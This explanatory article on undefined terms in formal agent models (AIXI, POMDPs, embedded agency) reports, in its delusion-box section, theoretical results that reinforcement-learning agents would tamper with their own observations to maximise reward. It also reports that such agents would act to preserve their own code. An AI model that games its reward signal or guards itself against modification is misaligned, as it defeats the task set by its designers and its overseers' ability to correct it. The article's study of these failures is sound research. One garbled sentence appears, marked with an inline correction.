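# Observations, actions and rewards as undefined terms in models of agents, and attempts to define them physically or computationally

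## How standard models use observations, actions and rewards, and why they leave them undefined

In artificial intelligence, economics and control theory, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Formal models of agents use three kinds of signal. Observations carry information to the agent, actions carry its influence outward, and rewards are numbers that the agent receives at each step and that measure how well it is doing. Researchers use a large body of mathematics to work out which actions bring in the most reward. The mathematics doesn't define what makes an event in a robot, an animal or a running program an observation, an action or a reward, so the person applying the model decides.

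Standard models of agents treat observations, actions and rewards as *primitives*, which is the logician's name for terms that a theory uses without defining, as geometry uses "point" and "line". Several lines of research have tried to replace these primitives with *reductions*, which define them by quantities in the physical or computational description of a system, so that someone could check whether an observation or an action is present.

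### The protocol

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a very minimal model of an agent and its environment. An *interface* is a pair of finite sets $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O})$, the possible actions and the possible observations, with at least two members each. The model requires only that the members of each set be distinguishable. The agent and environment take turns emitting actions and observations, and the record so far is a *history*. An agent is a function $\lambda$ that takes any history ending in an observation and returns a probability for each action. An environment is a function $e$ that takes any history ending in an action and returns a probability for each observation. Most of the literature would call $\lambda$ the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the next action from the history, but this model defines the agent as the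 policy itself.

In Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the agent emits an action $a_t$ at step $t$ and receives a pair $(o_t, r_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation and the reward $r_t$ is a real number. The agent's task is to make the sum of its rewards large. Each reward is usually multiplied by a discount weight first, and the weights have a finite sum so that an endless run still has a finite total. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states the underlying idea as a hypothesis in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Reward differs from *utility* in that the agent receives it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses a utility $u(\tau)$, which assigns a number to a whole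 trajectory $\tau$, and an agent can have such a utility without ever receiving any signal of its value.

A thermostat with two states is a simple example. Each minute, a room is either cold or warm. A metal strip copies the room's current state, and a heater is on exactly when the strip's state is cold. The room then changes as follows.

| Room now | Heater | Chance that the room is warm next minute |
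|---|---|---|
| cold | on | 1 |
| warm | on | 1 |
| cold | off | 0 |
| warm | off | 1/2 |

Suppose an engineer declares the strip and the heater together to be the agent. Then $\mathcal{O}$ is {cold, warm}, $\mathcal{A}$ is {on, off}, the policy is "on after cold, off after warm", and the table is the environment. Under this policy, every cold minute leads to a warm one, and a warm minute is equally likely to lead to either, so in the long run the room is warm two minutes in three. If the engineer also declares a reward of 1 for each warm minute and 0 for each cold one, the thermostat averages 2/3, while a heater stuck in the "on" position would average 1. If the reward also includes a penalty for fuel use, the thermostat can score higher than the stuck heater. The table is the same in every case, and the engineer adds the reward to it.

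People disagree on whether such a simple device counts as an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence count even thermostats as agents, but its own argument concerns a stricter kind of agency that involves deliberating with a model of the world. The protocol covers agents in both senses.

### Two instances: the POMDP and AIXI

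In the thermostat the agent sees everything about the room that matters. Real sensors show less, and the usual model for that case is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of hidden states $z$, a set of observations $x$ and a set of actions $a$. At each step the hidden state moves according to a transition function $T$, the new state produces an observation with probabilities $\Omega$, and a reward function $R$ pays out:

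$$z_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid z_{t+1}), \qquad r_{t+1} = R(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1}).$$

Because the agent never sees $z$, it carries a belief $b$, a probability for each hidden state, and revises it by Bayes's rule after taking action $a$ and seeing $x'$:

$$b'(z') \propto \Omega(x' \mid z') \sum_z T(z' \mid z, a)\, b(z).$$

Suppose a strip misreads the room one time in ten, and the agent remembers whether its heater was on. After a minute with the heater on, $T$ gives "warm" a probability of 1, so a reading of "cold" must be an error and the agent still believes the room is warm. If the room was certainly warm a minute ago and the heater has been off since, $T$ makes the two states equally likely, and a reading of "cold" then makes a cold room nine times as probable as a warm one.

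An agent in a POMDP typically knows $T$, $\Omega$ and $R$, or learns them within a fixed family. AIXI, an ideal agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts with almost no such knowledge. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice at step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

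The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Each such program is a possible model of the environment. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits shorter has about a thousand times the weight. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the record so far. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ represent planning, in which the agent picks the best action at each of its own turns and averages over the possible observations and rewards at each of the environment's turns.

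The same calculation can be used to score any agent, not just the best possible one. The score is the agent's average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents this score as a formal measure of intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound. So at least one serious proposal for what intelligence is depends on observations, actions and rewards.

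Hutter calls the theory complete, meaning that it leaves no gaps to fill in later. He also says that one can fix "any finite action and perception space", along with the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$. He mentions a limb movement and a camera image only in brackets, as examples of what an action or an observation might be. The theory is complete in that the formula determines everything else once someone has supplied the action and perception spaces and said which part of each program's output counts as the reward.

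Both models describe a *Cartesian* agent, named after Descartes's division of mind from matter. As *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* explains, such models assume that the universe splits crisply into agent and environment, and that the two affect each other only through actions and observations. Neither assumption holds for agents that their environment computes and can alter, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls *embedded*.

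### A circle of definitions, and a symmetry

Textbook explanations of these terms tend to be circular. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the environment "the system the agent interacts with", and *Agents and Environments*, a textbook chapter, describes an agent as something that acts in an environment. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an observation as what an environment allows the agent to observe. This circularity is reasonable in sentences meant to orient the reader, since the sets and functions specify the model. But the functions presuppose the sets. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), modelling an environment requires defining a transition function and a reward function, both of which already take actions as an input. Baltieri (2023) remarks in the lecture slides *Defining agency*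 that reinforcement learning explains agency, or doesn't, by not defining other concepts.

The formalism does little to fix what counts as an observation or an action. Abel and colleagues remark in passing that swapping the set of observations with the set of actions turns every environment into an agent and every agent into an environment. An environment is defined as a function from histories ending in an action to probabilities over observations. After the swap, it is a function from histories ending in an observation to probabilities over actions, which is exactly the definition of an agent.

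In the thermostat example, then, the room can be the agent. It observes whether the heater is on or off, and it acts by being warm or cold. Its policy is to turn warm after "on", to stay cold after "off" if it was cold, and to choose between warm and cold at random after "off" if it was warm. The definitions allow this, and it sounds silly only because of what people know about rooms and heaters. The swap does depend on the definitions placing the same requirements on actions and observations. An earlier paper, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, required at least two actions but allowed a single observation. Under that rule, an agent with only one possible observation could not swap roles with its environment, because that observation would become the only action available after the swap.

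Reward distinguishes the agent from its environment only because the modeller has chosen which side receives it. The modeller could also give the room a reward of 1 for every minute in which the heater is off, and the room's average reward would then be 2/3 per minute.

An agent's *empowerment* is the amount of information that can flow from its actions to its later observations, and its *plasticity* is the amount that can flow from its observations to its later actions. In the main theorem of the same paper, Abel and colleagues prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. They speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both nonzero. This test would exclude a machine that ignores its inputs, but it cannot identify which of two coupled systems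 is the agent, because the theorem implies that if one passes, so does the other.

### Why the practice survives

None of this has troubled researchers much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the loop between agent and environment the central picture of its subject, and there are good reasons to leave the terms in that picture undefined.

The simplest reason for leaving the terms undefined is that whoever builds a machine knows how it is wired. In *Agents and Environments*, an agent consists of a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn light, sound and bumps into percepts for the controller, and actuators turn the controller's commands into movement. From the controller's side, the body and the outside world form a single system that takes commands and returns percepts. An engineer can find out what the controller observes by tracing the wiring. The chapter also shows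 why the engineer may want to choose carefully which event counts as the action. A program that shops for a household can issue a command to buy paper when the shop has run out. If the engineer counts the purchase, rather than the command, as the action, the program has failed to act.

Sutton and Barto's rule of thumb is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors, linkages and sensors, and an animal's muscles and bones. It also includes the computation of the reward, even if that takes place inside the animal's skull, because the reward sets the task and an agent that could rewrite it at will would have no task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

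A definition that fixed one correct line between agent and environment would also take away a choice that is useful to designers. For a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes chemicals, Sutton and Barto suggest that the actions could be target temperatures that simpler controllers then bring about. For a robot arm that must move smoothly, motor voltages are a better choice. One robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation another faces. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one description of a driver's actions, which might be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where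 to go, or whether the choice is free.

Leaving the terms undefined also makes theorems more general. Leike and Hutter note that an optimal policy exists in every environment of their very broad class if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights are summable. This result doesn't depend on what an action is, so a physical definition of "action" would add an unnecessary condition and make the theorem cover fewer cases.

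In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) seeks a vocabulary for agents that any of the disciplines studying them can use. Psychologists speak of an organism that receives stimuli and sends responses to its environment, while control engineers speak of a controller that receives the state and sends control signals to a plant. Sutton takes these to be the same idea under different names. He keeps what the fields share and drops what belongs to only one of them, so the model may contain nothing about vision, objects, three-dimensional space or language. He prefers "observation" to "sensation" partly because it avoids the question of whether machines have sensations. He places the reward in the world because most disciplines treat it as a number that arises outside the agent's direct control. On this view, the terms are undefined on purpose, because defining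 them by the physics of nerves, for example, would make the model unusable in economics.

Researchers can even measure something like agency without defining it. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the system succeeds about half the time. This measures behaviour and doesn't require defining a goal or a belief. There is also a philosophical defence of leaving such terms undefined. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every attribution of agency is relative to choices an observer makes.

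For anyone who has built the system or posed the task, these reasons seem to me-free inspection hard to beat.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "For anyone who has built the system or posed the task, these reasons are hard to beat."]

### The detection problem

The same reasons for leaving the terms undefined don't help when nobody has specified which parts of a system are its observations, actions and rewards. For instance, Sutton and Barto's rule of thumb places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily in the environment, so it can only be applied once the agent has been identified. In the thermostat, the strip bends with the room's temperature and the heater switches on or off depending on the strip, so neither can do anything arbitrarily.

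The *detection problem* is to find a method for identifying agents without using the labels. Given a list of variables and the rule by which they change together, the method should determine which parts, if any, sense, act and pursue something, and what they pursue. *Defining agents* describes nearly the same problem, as the search for a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and where. The motive is practical, since such a criterion could in theory reveal whether an AI system contains an agent, and might help to locate its values.

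Describing the model in physical terms does not by itself solve the detection problem. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats agent and environment as two coupled systems that depend on each other only through certain "port" variables. But these ports are located at "the chosen system boundary and scale", and in the detection problem no one has chosen a boundary or scale yet.

A solution in "computable terms" could be a definition by what a system computes, such as "an observation is an input to a function that the system evaluates". It could also be a definition that an algorithm can check, halting with a yes or a no for any description it receives. A definition can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, "contains a program that gives the same outputs as program P on every input" describes what a system computes, but a theorem that Henry Rice published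 in 1953 shows that no algorithm can decide such questions in general. An algorithm can easily check "consists of exactly three variables", which has nothing to do with computation.

AIXI shows how wide the gap can be. Its definition mentions only programs, their lengths and their outputs. In 2012 Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though it may never signal that they have settled. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon, in its original form, is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that no such procedure can reliably tell whether two actions have exactly equal value. Another is that the original value function conditions on the agent surviving forever. They recovered limit computability by changing the value function and accepting an agent that comes within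 a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The thermostat doesn't have this difficulty. It has three variables, so there are only seven non-empty groups of variables that might be the agent, and a computer could test them all in an instant if it were given a criterion for what counts as the agent. At least three of the seven could plausibly be called the agent.

If the agent is the strip alone, it observes the room and acts by reading "cold" or "warm". The heater is then part of the environment and responds to the reading, much as a robot's motors do for Sutton and Barto. If the agent is the strip and the heater together, as the engineer declared earlier, its action is "on" or "off" and the environment is only the room. The mathematics differs only in the names of the actions, because "reads cold" and "on" always occur together.

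The agent could also be all three together, a heated building that keeps itself warm. The environment is then whatever determines whether a warm room loses its heat, such as a draught that blows in half of all minutes. The building observes the draught and acts by presenting a warm or a cold room to the world. Its policy is to always go from cold to warm, and to go from warm to cold only when the draught blows. This satisfies the definition of an agent, although the building has no effect on the draught. It would fail the speculative test of Abel and colleagues, because its actions don't influence what it observes. The strip, the strip with the heater, and the room on the other side of the interface would all pass. All of these descriptions assign the same probabilities to every sequence of cold and warm minutes, so watching the room can't distinguish between them.

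## What a model loses when the three terms are stipulated

The different ways of drawing a line around the thermostat all assign the same probabilities to every sequence of cold and warm minutes. But researchers also use models of agents to work out which policy is best, what would happen if the agent broke, and sometimes whether there is an agent at all. When a modeller stipulates the observations, actions and rewards, the answers to these questions depend on the stipulation, or the model cannot provide them. Some of these losses affect even a designer who knows the machine's wiring, while others matter only to an observer who has not been told what counts as its observations, actions and rewards.

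### What counts as optimal

Suppose the thermostat's engineer sets a reward of 1 for each warm minute and a penalty of 0.3 for each minute with the heater on. Under the engineer's table, the best policy leaves the heater on all the time and averages 0.7 per minute. The table's only uncertain entry is for a warm room with the heater off, and the uncertainty comes from the draught that blows in half of all minutes. If the engineer includes the coming minute's draught in the state to which the agent responds, the best policy is to run the heater only when a draught is coming. This always keeps the room warm with the heater on half the time, and it averages 0.85. This policy is now optimal in the model, but the thermostat can't follow it because the engineer hasn't installed a draught sensor.

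Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that the problem arises throughout the theory of reinforcement learning. A modeller can rewrite any random environment as a deterministic one by adding to its state all the random numbers it will ever use. A simulated game already comes close to this, because its random number generator fixes every "chance" event in advance. The optimal policy for such a state is one for a player who knows every dice roll beforehand. The optimal policy and its score therefore depend on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment, although the average score of a fixed policy does not, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the totals.

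So does the *Bellman error*, a quantity that many learning algorithms try to make small. Let $f(s,a)$ be a learner's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}$ recalculates this estimate by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a') \,\right],$$

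where $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The Bellman error is the gap between $f$ and $\mathcal{T}f$. It is zero when $f$ gives the true optimal values, although *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that otherwise its size is only loosely related to how far $f$ is from the truth. The expectation averages over everything that might follow from $s$, so the error has no definite value until someone has said what $s$ is.

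Abel and colleagues describe Jiang's example of a neural network that processes a learner's observations. One could count the random number generator and all the layers of the network as the agent, so that the state is whatever reaches the first layer, such as the screen of a video game. If only the last few layers count as the agent, the earlier layers are part of the environment, and the agent receives a short list of features instead of a screen.

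In Jiang's smallest case, the Bellman error depends on which layers count as the agent, even though the network, screens and rewards stay the same. Two screens, A and B, are equally likely, the player has only one action, and the game ends after one step with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose the early layers turn both screens into the same features, and the network predicts a reward of 0.5 each time. If the whole network is the agent, there are two states with true values of 1 and 0, and the Bellman error is 0.5 in each. If only the last layers are the agent, there is one state with an average reward of 0.5, and the Bellman error is zero.

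The guarantees that theorists offer change as well. A standard type of bound says that the learner will earn at least

$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})},$$

where $v^*$ is the best possible score, $C$ measures how well the data cover the actions, $\epsilon$ is the error from having limited data, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the squared distance between the true values and the closest function the learner can represent. With unlimited data and a single action, $\epsilon = 0$ and $C = 1$. For the last layers alone, the bound promises 0.5. For the whole network, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0.25 and the bound promises $-0.5$, which is worthless in a game where no reward is negative. A player with only one action can't do anything wrong in either case.

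The last layers receive the same data under both descriptions, so no amount of data could determine which Bellman error is correct. Sutton and Barto had already constructed examples in which the error cannot be learned even from infinite data, and Jiang calls that result obvious once one sees that the error depends on the boundary. He doesn't conclude that algorithms for reducing the error are unsound, because those algorithms never estimate it directly.

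For a designer this is mostly a loss of guarantees. Many algorithms use only the numbers that come out of the network, so they run the same way wherever the theorist draws the boundary between agent and environment. The loss becomes practical when one system learns by imitating another. Jiang imagines a game that ends in a win with probability $p$, where good play raises $p$ from 0.5 towards 1. He then replaces the final random draw with a random jump to one of two states, each with its own winning button. An expert who can tell the states apart always wins, so has no reason to play well beforehand. A learner who can't tell them apart gets nothing useful from watching. Jiang warns of this kind of mismatch in work where some researchers have trained networks on the choices of planners that copy a simulated game's entire memory, including its random number generator.

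Jiang also proposes fixing this by stating every assumption in terms of averages of the learner's outputs over data that its possible policies would generate. In the example with two screens, the guarantee is then 0.5 under both descriptions. This removes the ambiguity for a theorist who already has a learner, its actions and its rewards, but it doesn't help an observer find them.

### The falling anvil

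In AIXI's formula, the actions come from a maximisation outside all of the candidate programs, so none of these programs can describe an event that changes the rule for choosing later actions. The usual illustration is an AIXI that drops an anvil on the computer it runs on. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI wouldn't learn the danger even from a sensor aimed at the computer's memory cells. It could learn to predict the sensor's readings and still be confident that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories.

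*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who deals with his world from outside, as AIXI does, with Emmy, who is made of the same parts as the world around her. The thermostat is like Emmy. Suppose its strip sits next to a constantly running heater and eventually loses its bend, after which the heater never switches off. An engineer who has declared the strip and the heater to be the agent cannot represent this change in the model, because the table lists how the room responds to the heater, while the strip's response to the room belongs to the policy, which the model treats as a fixed function.

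AIXI can represent its own end in a limited way. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability represents the chance that the interaction stops. This is the closest thing to death in the model. The model cannot represent damage that leaves the agent running with a different policy.

AIXI's defenders have several replies. Hutter, as Bensinger reports, suggests that a human supervisor could hold a reward button and lower AIXI's reward as it starts to lift the anvil. This works only if the supervisor acts before the anvil lands, and only for dangers the supervisor foresees. Hutter has also argued that people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along well enough. Others point out that any creature that learns by trial and error can make a fatal first mistake. This is true of learning from one's own accidents, but people also avoid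 accidents they have never had, by reasoning from what anvils do to other objects to what one would do to them. Such reasoning requires a hypothesis in which the reasoner is one of the objects, which matters to anyone designing a robot that can reach its own circuits.

The most direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call such an agent *joint AIXI*. It treats the whole record $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, in which each percept $e$ is an observation together with its reward, as a single string that one random process might have produced. A hypothesis $\nu_i$ with a starting weight of $w_i$ has a later weight proportional to $w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_t)$, so it gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Joint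 AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about its environment, whereas ordinary AIXI weights hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts.

Before this paper, researchers usually assumed that such an agent would fail, and the assumption motivated more elaborate designs. Wyeth and Hutter prove one such failure, in an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes, because the total probability it assigns to the true percepts never drops below some positive constant. For joint AIXI, that probability goes to zero along some sequence of actions.

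They also prove that a small change prevents this. If one rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they always add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictions eventually become right in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, for any sequence of actions, provided the interaction never stops. Since rescaling removes only the probability of a stop, the two results together show that the original version kept assigning the missing probability to a stop that never came, rather than to a wrong percept.

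The proof lets an adversary choose the troublesome sequence of actions, which is uncomputable. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether the agent would behave badly when choosing its own actions. Nobody knows whether the rescaled version can learn random environments, either. The theorems show that putting actions inside the model can damage prediction, but they don't concern an anvil or establish that an agent that models its own actions would understand its own destruction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly treats joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong, as Wyeth and Hutter intended. It adds that joint AIXI is probably not *lower semicomputable*, meaning that no program can approximate it from below. The record that the agent produces might then match none of its own hypotheses.

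### The delusion box

A reward in these models is a number that arrives through a channel, and the theory has no term for what produced it. Suppose the thermostat's reward is 1 for each minute in which the strip reads "warm". The thermostat receives the same reward whether the strip is warmed by a heater or by a candle underneath it.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the agent alter its own observations. They split the environment into an inner environment and a *delusion box*, and every observation passes through the box on its way to the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program $d$ for the box to run. If the inner environment sends $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At the start, $d$ leaves observations unchanged. They consider four ideal learners, all modelled on AIXI but with different utilities, and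 ask which would reprogram the box.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to give itself a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest string of observations that passes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
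| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because its own program's output can't tell it about the inner environment |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent takes two lines. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects to earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth more than $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if everything goes perfectly when there is no box. The agent therefore switches to the box at the latest when

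$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that could average 0.7 without the box, like the heater that is always on, would switch by the time it thought the box 77% likely. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", without claiming full proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the version that learns to behave similarly.

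Orseau and Ring then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a simpleton program that sets the box to report a reward of 0. The box reports a reward of 1 as long as the original program is running, so an optimal reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The designer's task no longer motivates the reinforcement-learning agent at all. In 2012, Orseau and Ring went further and had the environment compute the agent itself.

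This loss directly affects designers. Sutton and Barto's advice to place the computation of the reward outside the agent is a sound way to set up a problem, but a sufficiently capable machine in the real world may interfere with that computation.

### Goals about the world

Three of the four agents use the box because their utility depends only on their inputs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes making utility depend instead on an agent's beliefs about the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which he cannot see or hear as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness still matters to him.

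Hibbard's agent works out its utility in two steps. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, it first picks the most probable model of its environment, $q_0$. It then considers each possible history $z$ of the model's hidden states and averages a utility defined on those states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

Hibbard works through an example with three switches, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step $r$ takes the old value of $s$, and $v$ takes the old value of $r$. With probability 0.99, $s$ turns on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on and turns off otherwise. The rest of the time it does the opposite. The switches usually run through a cycle of seven configurations, with an occasional slip. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and scores 1 whenever it guesses $r$ correctly. It also has a delusion box that can replace its view of $s$ and $v$ with anything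 it chooses. If it used the box, it couldn't tell when the cycle had slipped, and its guesses would get worse. The agent's own model predicts this, and Hibbard proves that the agent doesn't use the box.

The proof depends on the random slips. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing more by observing, so it no longer has this reason to avoid the delusion box. He gives two worked examples but no general theorem. The agent also needs a good model. A short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

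A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent has to find exactly one variable in its model that fits. If none fits, or several do, the goal has no clear meaning. Hibbard accepts this limitation and thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that fit.

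Even a description that fits at first may stop fitting when the agent changes its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its *ontology*, the set of states and objects in its model. Suppose its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no such atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids this crisis because its utility depends only on percepts, and the set of possible percepts never changes. But that same dependence on percepts leads the reinforcement-learning agent to the delusion box. Designers so far have no general way to specify a goal that is about the world and also survives every change of model.

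De Blanc suggests translating the old goal by finding a map $\phi$ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a map back. The agent should be able to use either model to approximate the other's predictions. If it translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. The utility of a new state is then the old utility averaged over the distribution that $\phi$ assigns to it.

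He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. A search from ten random starting points found several solutions. In the best one, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle cell was split almost evenly between the old corridor's two inner cells. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, which is the desired result.

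De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also keeps the agent's possible actions and observations fixed while the rest of the model changes, and uses them to match the old model to the new one. It therefore redefines the agent's goal by relying on the other two undefined terms. Work on "bridge hypotheses" addresses the separate question of which physical events in the new model count as the old observations.

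### Whether there is an agent

Every function from histories to action probabilities is an agent in the protocol, so any system with such a function counts as one. The model also can't describe a time before the agent existed. This seldom matters to a designer, who put the agent there. But a biologist watching an embryo grow needs a model in which an agent can be absent at first and present later, and so does someone who wants to know whether a group of programs has begun to act as a single agent.

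In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) trace this gap to the common definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. The definition assumes that the agent already has a clear boundary and goals. They object that it leaves out the process that produces them, which may also be a kind of intelligence. Giving the agent a "universal goal", in the way that AIXI has a universal prior over environments, wouldn't help, because any action that served one part of such a goal would work against another.

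Their alternative draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon and his idea of *individuation*, the formation of individuals from something that doesn't yet have settled boundaries. They give the example of two people arguing. The disagreement keeps the exchange going, and each point that they settle becomes a structure that both support from then on. In general, they describe a chain in which structures and operations alternate,

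$$S_1 \to O_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to S_3 \to \cdots$$

Each structure limits which operations can come next, and each operation turns one structure into another. This chain of structures and operations may be nearly random at first. If they come to constrain each other so that some keep recurring, an individual has formed, though it may later fall apart. A computational analogy is a program that rewrites its own code.

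Weinbaum and Veitas describe how agents come to be, but they don't give a test for identifying one. They say their central concept "can never be spoken of clearly". It also rules out very little, since they find some limited intelligence in galaxies, rivers and tools. In the thermostat example, the strip, the strip with the heater, and the whole heated building all show a recurring pattern of structure and operation, so an observer would still have to choose which one to call the agent.

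## Agents computed by their own environment

A model can describe how an agent forms, changes and dies only if the agent is made of the same material as everything else in it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) arrives at such a model by starting with an ordinary agent and separating it less from the world at each step. The final equation contains no actions or observations, but it still contains a utility, and someone still has to specify where the agent is.

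### Moving the agent into the world

They begin with an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step $t$, its policy $\pi_t$ reads the last observation and outputs an action together with the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next. "Policy" here means the whole program and everything it has stored, so the agent remembers an observation only by writing it into its next policy. The value of a policy after a history $h$ is

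$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h a_t o_t) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h a_t o_t)\big].$$

Here $\rho(o_t \mid h a_t)$ is the probability that the environment returns observation $o_t$, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1 for the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight for step $t$. The equation averages over the policy's possible outputs and the environment's possible responses, then adds this step's utility to the value of everything that follows. The policy must also run within fixed limits on computing time and memory. Orseau and Ring take these limits from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who defined the best agent as the best program that a given machine can run, and that machine is still outside the environment.

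The next step moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The policy can now only propose its successor, $\pi'_t$. The environment reads the proposal and returns the policy that will actually run, $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be different if a technician has upgraded the program or a fault has flipped a bit. This makes ordinary observations redundant, because the environment can deliver a camera image by changing some of the bits in $\pi_{t+1}$. Ordinary actions are redundant too, because the environment can read an intended movement from $\pi'_t$. Orseau and Ring drop both:

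$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h \pi_t \pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h \pi_t \pi'_t \pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h \pi_t \pi'_t)\big].$$

The history $h$ is now a list of policies, actual and proposed. Unlike AIXI, this agent can in principle predict changes to its own code. But an environment that can read an agent's code can also base rewards on that code. For any agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1, so no reinforcement-learning agent can eventually do as well as all the others in every environment.

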